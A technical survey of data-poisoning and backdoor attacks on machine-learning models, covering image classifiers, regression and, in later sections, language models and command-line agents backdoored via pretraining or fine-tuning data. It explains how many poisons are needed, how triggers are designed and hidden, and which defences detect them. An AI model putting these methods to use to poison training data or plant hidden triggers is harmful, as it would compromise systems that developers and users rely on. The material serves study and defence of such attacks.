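Most linear classifiers train with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. A constant C sets how much the classification loss counts relative to that penalty, so a high C means weak regularisation. Cinà and colleagues tested C = 1 and C = 100 and found the classifiers with C = 100 easier to poison. They cite an earlier explanation by Demontis and colleagues that strongly regularised classifiers are smoother functions of their inputs.

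The averaging argument suggests how this works. The attacker mixes samples of their own, so a poison is close to the average of the victim's 4s or frogs but not equal to it. With 3,072 numbers per image and only 375 training examples, a linear classifier can almost always find some combination of pixels that separates the poisons from the real images, but it needs large weights because the differences are small. A weakly regularised classifier will learn those weights and then misclassify new images. Strong regularisation keeps the weights small and leaves the poisons misclassified, which is what the victim would want. If this is right, BetaPoisoning makes the CIFAR-10 data separable only with large weights, rather than impossible to separate with a flat boundary, which is how Cinà and colleagues describe its aim.

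### Finding the cluster

Poisons that all aim for the densest spot end up close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, plotted them and saw a tight clump near the average of the invaded class. They built four defences on this observation:

- The neighbour-distance defence flags an example if its average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is below a threshold.
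- The mean-distance defence flags an example if it lies within a threshold distance of the other class's average.
- The clustering defence sorts the suspect class's examples into groups by their distance from the other class's average, and flags the nearest group. It needs no threshold.
- The neighbour-label defence finds the most common label among the nearest tenth of the dataset and among the nearest fifth, and flags the example if they differ. A poison's closest neighbours are mostly other poisons, while genuine images surround the clump.

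They tested the defences on two-class problems, such as telling the digit 4 from the digit 6, in which poisons made up 20 per cent of the data. Each cell in the table gives precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisons, followed by recall, the share of poisons that the defence flagged.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
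| Mean distance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |
| Clustering | 100% / 100% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 98% |
| Neighbour label | 55% / 100% | 62% / 98% | 39% / 95% |

On MNIST, the neighbour-label defence would discard about a fifth of the clean images along with the poisons. The other defences look nearly perfect, but the test favoured them because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which examples are poisons. For the mean-distance defence, thresholds between 5 and 7 gave perfect scores, while lower ones missed poisons and higher ones flagged clean images. A defender with a new dataset would have to guess the settings. The mean-distance and clustering defences also need to know which class contains the poisons.

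Smaller attacks would probably be harder to catch. If poisons make up less than 5 per cent of the data, they cannot be the majority in any neighbourhood that contains a tenth of it, so the neighbour-label defence would usually miss them at its default setting. An attacker who knows about the defences could also spread the poisons out, for instance by mixing fewer prototypes so that each poison looks more like an individual image, but Cinà and colleagues found that poisons made from fewer prototypes did less damage. Gulciftci and Gursoy left attacks designed to evade their defences to future work.

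*Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* (Kara, Koprucu and Gursoy, 2022) examined BetaPoisoning on linear and non-linear models and showed that it was effective on the linear ones.

### Going to the corners instead

For linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, the rule that takes little compute is almost the reverse of BetaPoisoning's. Training minimises the squared error, so a point far from the regression line pulls strongly on it, and the attacker can choose the point's target value as well as its features.

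Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, first worked out an exact attack for this setting by following the gradient through training. According to their formula, each step moves a poison point's response value further from the clean model's line, until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. The strongest poisons ended up near the corners of that range, so an attacker who knows this can skip the search and place poisons there directly.

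StatP is a fast attack on data whose features and answers all lie between 0 and 1. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then queries the victim's model at each point and sets the answer to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the prediction. If the model predicts 0.3, the attacker sets the answer to 1, which makes the squared error 0.49 instead of 0.09. The attacker doesn't need to know the training algorithm or the model's parameters, but does need to query a model.

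On a dataset of house prices with 275 features, StatP took about 0.1 seconds. The best optimised attack took 337 seconds against ridge regression and 408 seconds against LASSO, two common regularised versions of linear regression. On loan data, StatP took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for the optimised attack on LASSO.

The optimised attack usually did more damage, but StatP beat it by 11 per cent on LASSO with the loan data and roughly matched it in two of the three tests on ridge regression. It also lost little effectiveness when the attacker had to work from a substitute dataset, with errors within 11.4 per cent of those from the original attack.

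Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage on a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, the optimised attack on LASSO changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139 per cent.

Extreme answers also make the poisons vulnerable to a simple defence. TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues propose in the same paper, fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points that the model predicts best, refits and repeats until nothing changes. As the model approaches the true line, the poisons stand out as the points with the largest errors. TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of the clean model's and took about 0.02 seconds, while older robust methods sometimes did worse than no defence. But TRIM requires the number of poisons as an input, which a real defender would have to estimate.

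### Some data resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest attacks on linear classifiers, with poisons equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied enormously between datasets.

Two ratios account for most of the variation. To compute them, Suya and colleagues project the data onto the clean classifier's weight vector, which gives each example a position on a line. On that line, they measure the distance between the two class averages, the spread within the classes, and the length of the stretch where the attacker may place poisons. A dataset should resist poisoning if the distance between the averages is large compared with both the spread and the stretch. The results for support vector machines follow.

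| Dataset | Clean error | Increase from poisoning | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 versus 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 versus 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
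| Enron (emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error on clean data is therefore not evidence that a model is hard to poison. Removing the 3 per cent of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary cut the spam filter's clean error to 0.2 per cent, but the filter remained just as easy to poison.

The length of the stretch matters for a reason that takes three steps to prove. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, so the poisoned model's error on clean data is at most its total training loss. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that loss is at most what the clean model would incur on the same poisoned data. The clean model's loss there is its ordinary loss plus whatever the poisons add, and no poison can cost more than the stretch allows. Altogether,

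error ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + stretch),

where ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. With a clean loss of 0.05, ε = 0.03 and a stretch of 4, no attack of any kind can push the error above 20 per cent. With a stretch of 100 the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

Suya and colleagues also work out the best possible attack for two bell-shaped classes in one dimension, under some simplifying conditions. This attack places poisons only at the two ends of the allowed range. If the range is long enough, the poisons reverse the classifier's answers, as the poisons at −6 did in the nearest-mean case.

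The evidence from real data is a correlation across a handful of datasets, and Adult fits the pattern only when the ratios exclude examples that the clean model already misclassifies. Still, the theory gives good reason to think the link is causal. It also suggests how much a filter can help. On Enron, a standard pair of filters raised the ratio of distance to stretch from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the classes overlapping as much as before. Poisoning still raised the error to 28.8 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent without the filters.

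### Linear heads on fixed extractors

A feature extractor can reduce the damage from poisoning by separating the classes more widely. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from several networks, and poisoning did less damage when the network was better. In that test, the defender also discarded any feature vector outside the range of the clean ones. A real attacker has the further problem of finding an image that produces the harmful features.

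Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much that problem costs. Their main attack, gradient cancelling, starts by choosing a bad head ω̂, which the attacker gets by corrupting a good one directly. It then looks for poisons that satisfy

∇L(clean data; ω̂) + ∇L(poisons; ω̂) = 0.

At ω̂ the two gradients cancel, so training that reaches ω̂ stays there. Because training a linear head is a convex problem, ordinary training should end at ω̂ or at an equally good fit, whereas for a deep network ω̂ would be only one of many possible stopping points. The attacker can therefore solve a single equation instead of the nested problem, without retraining the head along the way.

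Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisons to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They assumed the attacker knew the data, the extractor and the training procedure. They tested two extractors trained without labels, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet. The table gives the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 89.7 per cent with the first extractor and 93.0 per cent with the second.

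| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Gradient cancelling, any pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient cancelling, natural-looking images | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | not tested | 7.2 |

The head is easy to ruin, as the first row shows, but an attacker normally can't submit features directly. Without limits on the pixels, gradient cancelling produced images of pure noise with values 100 to 290 times larger than normal, which any check on the input range would reject. When the images had to look natural, the attack lost most of its effect.

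Feature matching recovers some of it by splitting the task in two. The attacker first computes harmful features, then uses the feature collision objective to alter real images until their features are close to the harmful ones. The 21.5-point drop against the ImageNet extractor is misleading because about 12 per cent of the poisons had abnormally large pixel values and caused most of it. After Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop was 7.2 points. With a weaker penalty on visible changes, the drop was 33.5 points before the same clean-up and 6.7 points after it.

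The ImageNet extractor gave higher clean accuracy but was easier to poison, which seems to conflict with the finding that better features give more protection. Accuracy alone is evidently a poor guide to how well an extractor protects against poisoning. Lu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 caused this result. The two extractors also differ in design and in the number of features, 2,048 against 512, so a head on the ImageNet extractor has four times as many weights to corrupt.

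Freezing the extractor helped most against unlearnable examples, an attack that adds faint noise to every training image so that the model learns the noise instead of the content. The attack cut the accuracy of a network trained from scratch by 75 points. When training started from a pre-trained extractor and updated all the layers, accuracy fell by 26 to 29 points. When the extractor stayed frozen, it fell by less than 8.

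## Why can a fixed patch or phrase plant a backdoor without any optimisation?

Feature collision and gradient matching take computation because the attacker cannot alter the input that the model will later misclassify. An attacker who can alter that input can skip this computation by picking a pattern that ordinary inputs lack, adding it to some training examples and giving those examples the label the attacker wants. The pattern then predicts that label perfectly, so ordinary training teaches the model to rely on it.

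### A bright pixel and a yellow sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) developed this attack for outsourced training in *BadNets*. They first attacked a convolutional network that classified MNIST digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in ordinary images. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels and trained the network on the enlarged set.

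The single-pixel trigger worked for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an ordinary network, and at least 99.9 per cent of triggered images got the attacker's label. A harder attack aimed to turn every triggered digit into the next one up, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. The network gave the intended wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and its error on clean images was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for the ordinary network.

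The attack still worked when poisons made up only 10 per cent of the training images. That is a large share for an outsider to control, though not for an attacker who runs the training. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size or the batch size to make training converge, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

They then attacked a detector that sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and was trained on 8,612 photographs. As triggers, they pasted pictures about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs, which they relabelled as speed limits. They report no poisoning rate for this experiment.

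| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed for two of the triggers, so the attack would pass the victim's test. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by between 4 and 12 points, and a victim who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem.

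The backdoor also partly survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network, kept its convolutional layers fixed and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. A network retrained in the same way from an unpoisoned one scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. The fixed layers still detected the trigger, although the retrained layers no longer mapped it to one particular wrong class.

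### Fifty-seven pairs of sunglasses

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered an attacker who can only add a few pictures to the training data and doesn't know the victim's network or the other training images. The victim was a face recognition network trained from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attacker wanted the network to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one chosen person.

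One attack pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces and labelled them all with the same person's name. The network then gave that name to about 90 per cent of test faces with the sunglasses pasted on. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at around 97.8 per cent, and other glasses never set off the backdoor.

Fifty-seven poisons are less than 0.01 per cent of the dataset, but if the chosen person was typical, they made up roughly a tenth of the pictures under that person's name. The average person appears in about 470 pictures, and the training program sampled the same number of pictures of each person.

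Chen and colleagues also made the glasses harder to see by blending them into the face:

new pixel = α × glasses pixel + (1 − α) × face pixel.

With α = 0.2, a face pixel of brightness 100 under a glasses pixel of 200 becomes 120. The attacker uses this faint version of the glasses in the training data and full-strength glasses at test time. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisons still gave a success rate above 90 per cent. The same number gave only 7 per cent with large black-framed reading glasses, probably because thin frames change much less of the face. With 577 poisons, every pair of glasses succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

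The choice of pattern mattered even more when the victim froze the feature extractor. A faint pattern of random noise over the whole picture needed 11 poisoned examples for a nearly perfect success rate, while a faint Hello Kitty cartoon needed 1,154 to reach 93 per cent. Freezing the extractor made some triggers harder to plant and others easier, presumably because its features responded far more strongly to some patterns than to others.

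### Counting poisons in a toy model

A model with one free weight shows why so few poisons can be enough. Let the score of an input be

x + v·g,

where x sums up the ordinary evidence, g is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and v is the weight that training gives to the trigger. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". Ordinary stop signs have x = −1.

The attacker adds m stop signs that carry the trigger and the label +1. Suppose the clean data have already settled how the model computes x, so that only v is free. Training minimises the squared error on the poisons plus a ridge penalty, λv²:

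m(−1 + v − 1)² + λv².

Setting the derivative to zero gives m(v − 2) + λv = 0, and so

v = 2m / (m + λ).

A stop sign with the trigger scores −1 + v, which is positive when v is above 1. This happens when the number of poisons, m, is greater than λ. With λ = 50, 25 poisons give a score of −0.33 and the attack fails. Fifty poisons give a score of 0, which is on the boundary, and 100 give +0.33, so the attack succeeds.

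The formula does not include the number of clean examples. Clean examples have g = 0, and v is multiplied by g, so they neither raise nor lower v. If λ is fixed, 100 poisons work as well among a billion clean examples as among a thousand. In the toy case of dogs and fish, feature collision also depended on a feature that the clean data did not constrain, but the attacker had to find that feature and push a poison along it by gradient descent. An attacker with a fixed trigger creates such a feature by choosing a pattern that nobody else uses.

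The result changes if λ grows with the dataset. Many training programs average the loss over all N examples and add a penalty cv², where c doesn't depend on N. Multiplying by N gives λ = cN, so the attacker needs m > cN, a fixed fraction of the data. Ordinary inputs that faintly contain the trigger have the same effect. If g varies randomly among the clean examples with variance σ², they add Nσ²v² to the loss, which acts as a penalty that grows with N. A patch in a corner that is always dark, or a nonsense phrase, avoids this second problem.

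Large models often see each example about once and never reach the minimum of the loss. Suppose each poison moves v by 1 per cent of the remaining distance to 2, and nothing moves it back. After m poisons,

v = 2(1 − 0.99ᵐ),

which passes 1 at the 69th poison however many clean examples lie in between. In this version the count decides again, but only as long as later training does not erode v.

The model also explains why faint triggers can work. Suppose the trigger has strength s in the training data, so that g = s in the poisons. Then v = 2ms / (ms² + λ). If the test trigger has the same strength, the attacker needs ms² > λ, so halving the strength quadruples the number of poisons. If the test trigger is at full strength, the attacker needs only m(2s − s²) > λ. Compared with using a full-strength trigger throughout, training at s = 0.2 takes 2.8 times as many poisons if the test trigger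 is at full strength, and 25 times as many if it is also at 0.2. Chen and colleagues exploited this advantage with their blended glasses. Raising the test trigger's strength also helped with the cartoon, where 115 poisons at 2 per cent strength gave 37 per cent success with a test trigger at 10 per cent strength and 83 per cent success with one at 20 per cent.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

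In a language model, the trigger is a phrase and the text after it serves as the label. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary document, a made-up tag as the trigger, and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). A model trained on such documents should produce gibberish whenever the tag appears.

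The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output, a standard score of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

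Larger models were trained on more clean text but also learn more from each example, so the two effects might have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues partly checked this by training the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different goal. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned texts that switched from English to German after the trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in a few batches. The researchers suspect that success depends partly on the number of separate updates on poisoned text.

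Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin words followed them. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they poisoned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) show mathematically that a backdoor's success in a linear model depends on πα², where π is the share of poisons and α is the strength of the trigger. This is the toy model's product of number and squared strength, with ordinary variation in the data acting as the penalty. They then add a neuron that squares its input. The poisons give this neuron a weight proportional to πα², and the trigger raises its output by α², so its contribution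 grows as πα⁴. With 100 times fewer poisons, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model but only 3.2 times stronger against the model with the squaring neuron.

This explains why dilution hurts the attacker less in a network that learns its own features. It does not explain why a constant number of poisons is enough, though Seddik and Seddik say it does. Their formula still depends on the share of poisons, so with the number of poisons fixed, 20 times as much clean data would require a trigger about twice as strong. Their main experiments also covered only shares from 1 to 36 per cent, using artificial data with the same averages and spread as real image sets. For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, the simpler explanation, that clean examples do not change its weight, seems closer to what happened.

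### Other counts and other goals

Later fine-tuning experiments also found thresholds, but at very different numbers of poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained in place of the whole model. The attack succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100 per cent of the time with 25, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

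*SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisons, even where 750 made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000 poisons, and near the threshold, success depended on the random seed. These results support the view that the number of poisons matters, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment.

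*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports the opposite for an attack that shifts a model's attitudes, for example by making it fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, which the article cites as evidence that the percentage matters. That comparison alone cannot settle the question, because if 2,000 poisons are already past the threshold, doubling them would make little difference whether the number or the percentage matters. A better test would keep the number of poisons fixed and change only the amount of clean data.

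A more serious objection, raised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), is that the 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish, not to steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Gibberish is easy to teach because any nonsense counts as success. The backdoor must also survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training.

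Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a harder goal, and it did survive. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoned only the pretraining text, and then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With poisons at 0.1 per cent of the text, about 500,000 documents, they gave the largest agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command.

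The success rate was 92.7 per cent when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, but 10.5 per cent when it was a fixed string of rare characters. The comparison isn't quite even, because the path was part of the user's request while the rare string sat in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. Success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 at 1.7 billion and 92.7 at 4 billion. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment does not separate the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their share of the text.

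The wording of the poisons also made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, gave the 92.7 per cent. Mock conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger gave only 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a fact it could use in any format, while clean training on real conversations overwrote the mock ones. The attacker did not have to optimise the poisons, but still had to design them well. It is therefore not safe to assume that 250 documents are enough to make an agent take harmful actions, and nobody has shown that they are.

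### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

The toy model assumed that the clean data had already determined x. If they have not, the trained model can fit the poisons' labels using either the trigger or anything else the poisons have in common. Clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, rule out the second option. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding such examples can turn a set of nearly harmless poisons into a working backdoor.

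Their digit experiment is the closest to *BadNets*. They fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The data also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. Afterwards the network almost always classified a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with the patch as a 7. It did so only 9.8 per cent of the time when the patch was added to the other four digits, which had never carried it in training.

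Then they added 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled. The network then classified 60.5 per cent of the other digits as a 7 when they carried the patch, while it misclassified at most 0.3 per cent of unpatched digits as a 7. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate for patched digits to 6.2 per cent. The extra images helped the attack only if they included unpatched 3s, from which the network could learn that a 3 without the patch is still a 3.

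Clarke and colleagues found a larger effect in the language model Qwen3-8B. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits that are not visible in another model's output if both started from the same weights. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

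Training on the poisons alone for just as long had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause. Without clean data, even twenty times as many poisons produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the examples were poisons, and fell to zero when all the examples were poisons.

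Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression that has one weight for the task and one for the trigger. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of poisons, n the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisons, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties on the task and the trigger. They assume that a is much smaller, because the task makes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name, so a model trained on poisons alone credits the trait to the task.

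With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3 per cent for 5,000 poisons alone and 76 per cent for the same number of poisons with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. As n grows without limit, L approaches p/(p + c). This limit is half of v in the toy model, with c in place of λ, so the toy model describes the case where the trigger already has all the necessary contrast. The attack still requires a minimum number of poisons, which was about 500 for Qwen3-8B with the 100,000 clean examples.

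The clean data must resemble the poisons. The German answers vanished when general instructions replaced all the ordinary number lists. Clean data was not always necessary, however, as a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisons alone. Both language models are small, and nearly all the runs trained LoRA adapters, so how often this happens in full-scale training is still unknown.

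Most earlier attacks already included the contrast between triggered and untriggered examples. *BadNets* kept the original digits alongside the triggered copies, and Souly and colleagues paired every triggered harmful request with an untriggered one that ended in a refusal. In *SilentCall*, too, the benign data kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. A company that tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone might therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

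### What the attacker gives up

A fixed trigger usually requires wrong labels. In the toy model, suppose the attacker puts the trigger on a real speed-limit sign, with x = +1 and the correct label +1. The quantity to minimise becomes mv² + λv², which is smallest at v = 0. The model already classifies the sign correctly, so training does not teach it the trigger. The attacker must therefore label a stop sign as a speed limit, which a reviewer can spot, unless they use methods that hide the trigger or make a correctly labelled image hard to recognise.

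Every poison also carries the same pattern. This repetition makes the attack work without optimisation, but it gives a reviewer something to search for, and some defences try to reconstruct the pattern from the finished model. Blending helps hide the pattern from people but requires more poisons.

The attacker must also get the trigger into the test input, which is harder with a road sign than with an uploaded file. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using file paths as triggers, because the victim's own machine supplies them. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisons. But the attacker can't control when this kind of backdoor fires, and an ordinary user could set it off during testing.

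Physical triggers add a difficulty because a camera never records them exactly the same way twice. With λ = 50 and 100 poisons, v is 1.33, so the model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign only if the trigger appears at 75 per cent or more of its training strength. Adding poisons lowers that threshold towards 50 per cent but never below it. Dim light, glare or distance could weaken a sticker trigger enough for the attack to fail.

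The patch's position can also matter. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so a patch that moves may look like a different input. Clarke and colleagues made their digit classifier distinguish positions by putting a harmless patch in the bottom left corner of half the images without the trigger. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so the trigger may work in more positions, especially if the poisons show it in several places.

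The traffic-sign poisons varied somewhat in this way. Gu and colleagues scaled the trigger to the size of each sign but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle, because they had no data on the angle. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph is little evidence of how often it would work in rain, at dusk or from a moving car.

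Chen and colleagues ran a larger test with real sunglasses and reading glasses. Five people wore each pair and were photographed from five angles. For each person, the poisons came from photographs of the other four and from digitally edited faces, because the attack needed both kinds to succeed. With the sunglasses, 40 poisons were enough for the attack to succeed on every photograph of two of the people. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs with 200 poisons.

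The reading glasses were less reliable, but after 80 poisons they worked for everyone from at least one of the five angles. One angle may be enough, because an attacker at a locked door can turn their head and try again.

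## Can the trigger and the wrong labels be hidden from someone who inspects the data?

A reviewer who opens a BadNets poison sees a stop sign with a coloured patch and the label "speed limit". The patch might pass for a sticker, but the label is plainly wrong, and the reviewer can find it without looking through the whole dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put 100 BadNets-style poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then ranked the training set by loss, using a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, many of them clearly mislabelled.

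### Why a patch on a correctly labelled image teaches little

The simplest way to avoid wrong labels is to put the patch only on images that already belong to the base class. Turner and colleagues tried this for every CIFAR-10 class. Even with the patch on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the attack success rate passed 50 per cent for only one class, whereas 75 poisoned images were enough when the labels were wrong.

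In the earlier toy model, where an input scores x for its content plus v if it carries the trigger, a correctly labelled poison left v at zero. Now suppose the attacker alters the speed-limit sign so that its content scores below +1, although a person still sees a speed-limit sign. With m such poisons, training minimises

m(x + v − 1)² + λv²,

which gives

v = m(1 − x) / (m + λ).

A stop sign with the trigger scores −1 + v, so the attack needs v above 1, which means m·(−x) > λ. With λ = 50, the attacker needs more than 50 poisons at x = −1, the same number as with mislabelled stop signs, and more than 100 at x = −0.5. At x = 0 no number of poisons is enough, because v approaches 1 without passing it. So unless the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time, making the content unclear is not enough, and the model has to score the content as the wrong class.

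### Making the content harder to learn

Turner and colleagues altered the content in two ways before adding the patch. One used a generative adversarial network, a model G that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. The attacker finds a latent vector z₁ that nearly reproduces the base-class image and another, z₂, that nearly reproduces an image from a different class, then generates

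x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

At τ = 0.2 the result lies a fifth of the way towards the wrong class. (The formula printed in the paper has the two weights swapped, but its pictures follow this version.)

The other way was to add adversarial noise. The attacker changes the pixels to raise a separately trained network's loss on the correct label, keeping the total change within a fixed distance. Turner and colleagues used a distance of 300, which is about 5 brightness levels for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image if the change is spread evenly. They chose the limits for both methods so that every image they looked at still matched its label.

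With adversarial noise and a fully visible patch, 75 poisoned images (1.5 per cent of the base class and 0.15 per cent of the dataset) gave an attack success rate above 50 per cent for half the classes. The victim models were trained from scratch, and their accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change.

Interpolation worked less well, and Turner and colleagues suggest the reason is that the generated images are blurry. A model can learn to use the patch when an image has few other clear features, yet ignore it when a sharp test image clearly shows something else. In the toy model, blurry poisons have x near 0, while adversarial noise pushes x below zero. Adding a little random noise to the poisons helped the attack but adding a lot hurt it, which fits this explanation.

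A victim that trains every layer could learn to classify the altered images correctly, as happened with feature collision. To check for this, Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on the poisons with the patch removed as the network trained. The loss stayed high, so the network was fitting these images mainly through the patch.

The patch itself still reveals the attack. To make it fainter, Turner and colleagues changed the pixels under it by only 16 levels. They also copied it into all four corners, because random cropping and mirroring made a patch in one corner almost useless. This version of the attack needed about 300 poisons. Whenever the faint patch worked on more than 20 per cent of test images, a full-strength patch at test time worked on nearly all of them.

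The attack did much worse in later tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated it with 500 poisons and a narrow network and got a success rate of 86 per cent. In their benchmark, it succeeded in 1 per cent of trials against networks trained from scratch. The benchmark's 8-level limit also applies to the patch, so the small patch had to be very faint. If the patch also stayed in one corner, as in the recreation, cropping and mirroring would have weakened it further.

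### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) combined the fixed trigger with feature collision so that the poisons don't contain the patch, which stays secret until the attacker uses it. The attacker picks a source class whose images the model is meant to misclassify when they carry the patch. The attacker then runs feature collision on an ordinary base-class image, using a patched source image as the target and changing each pixel by at most 16 levels.

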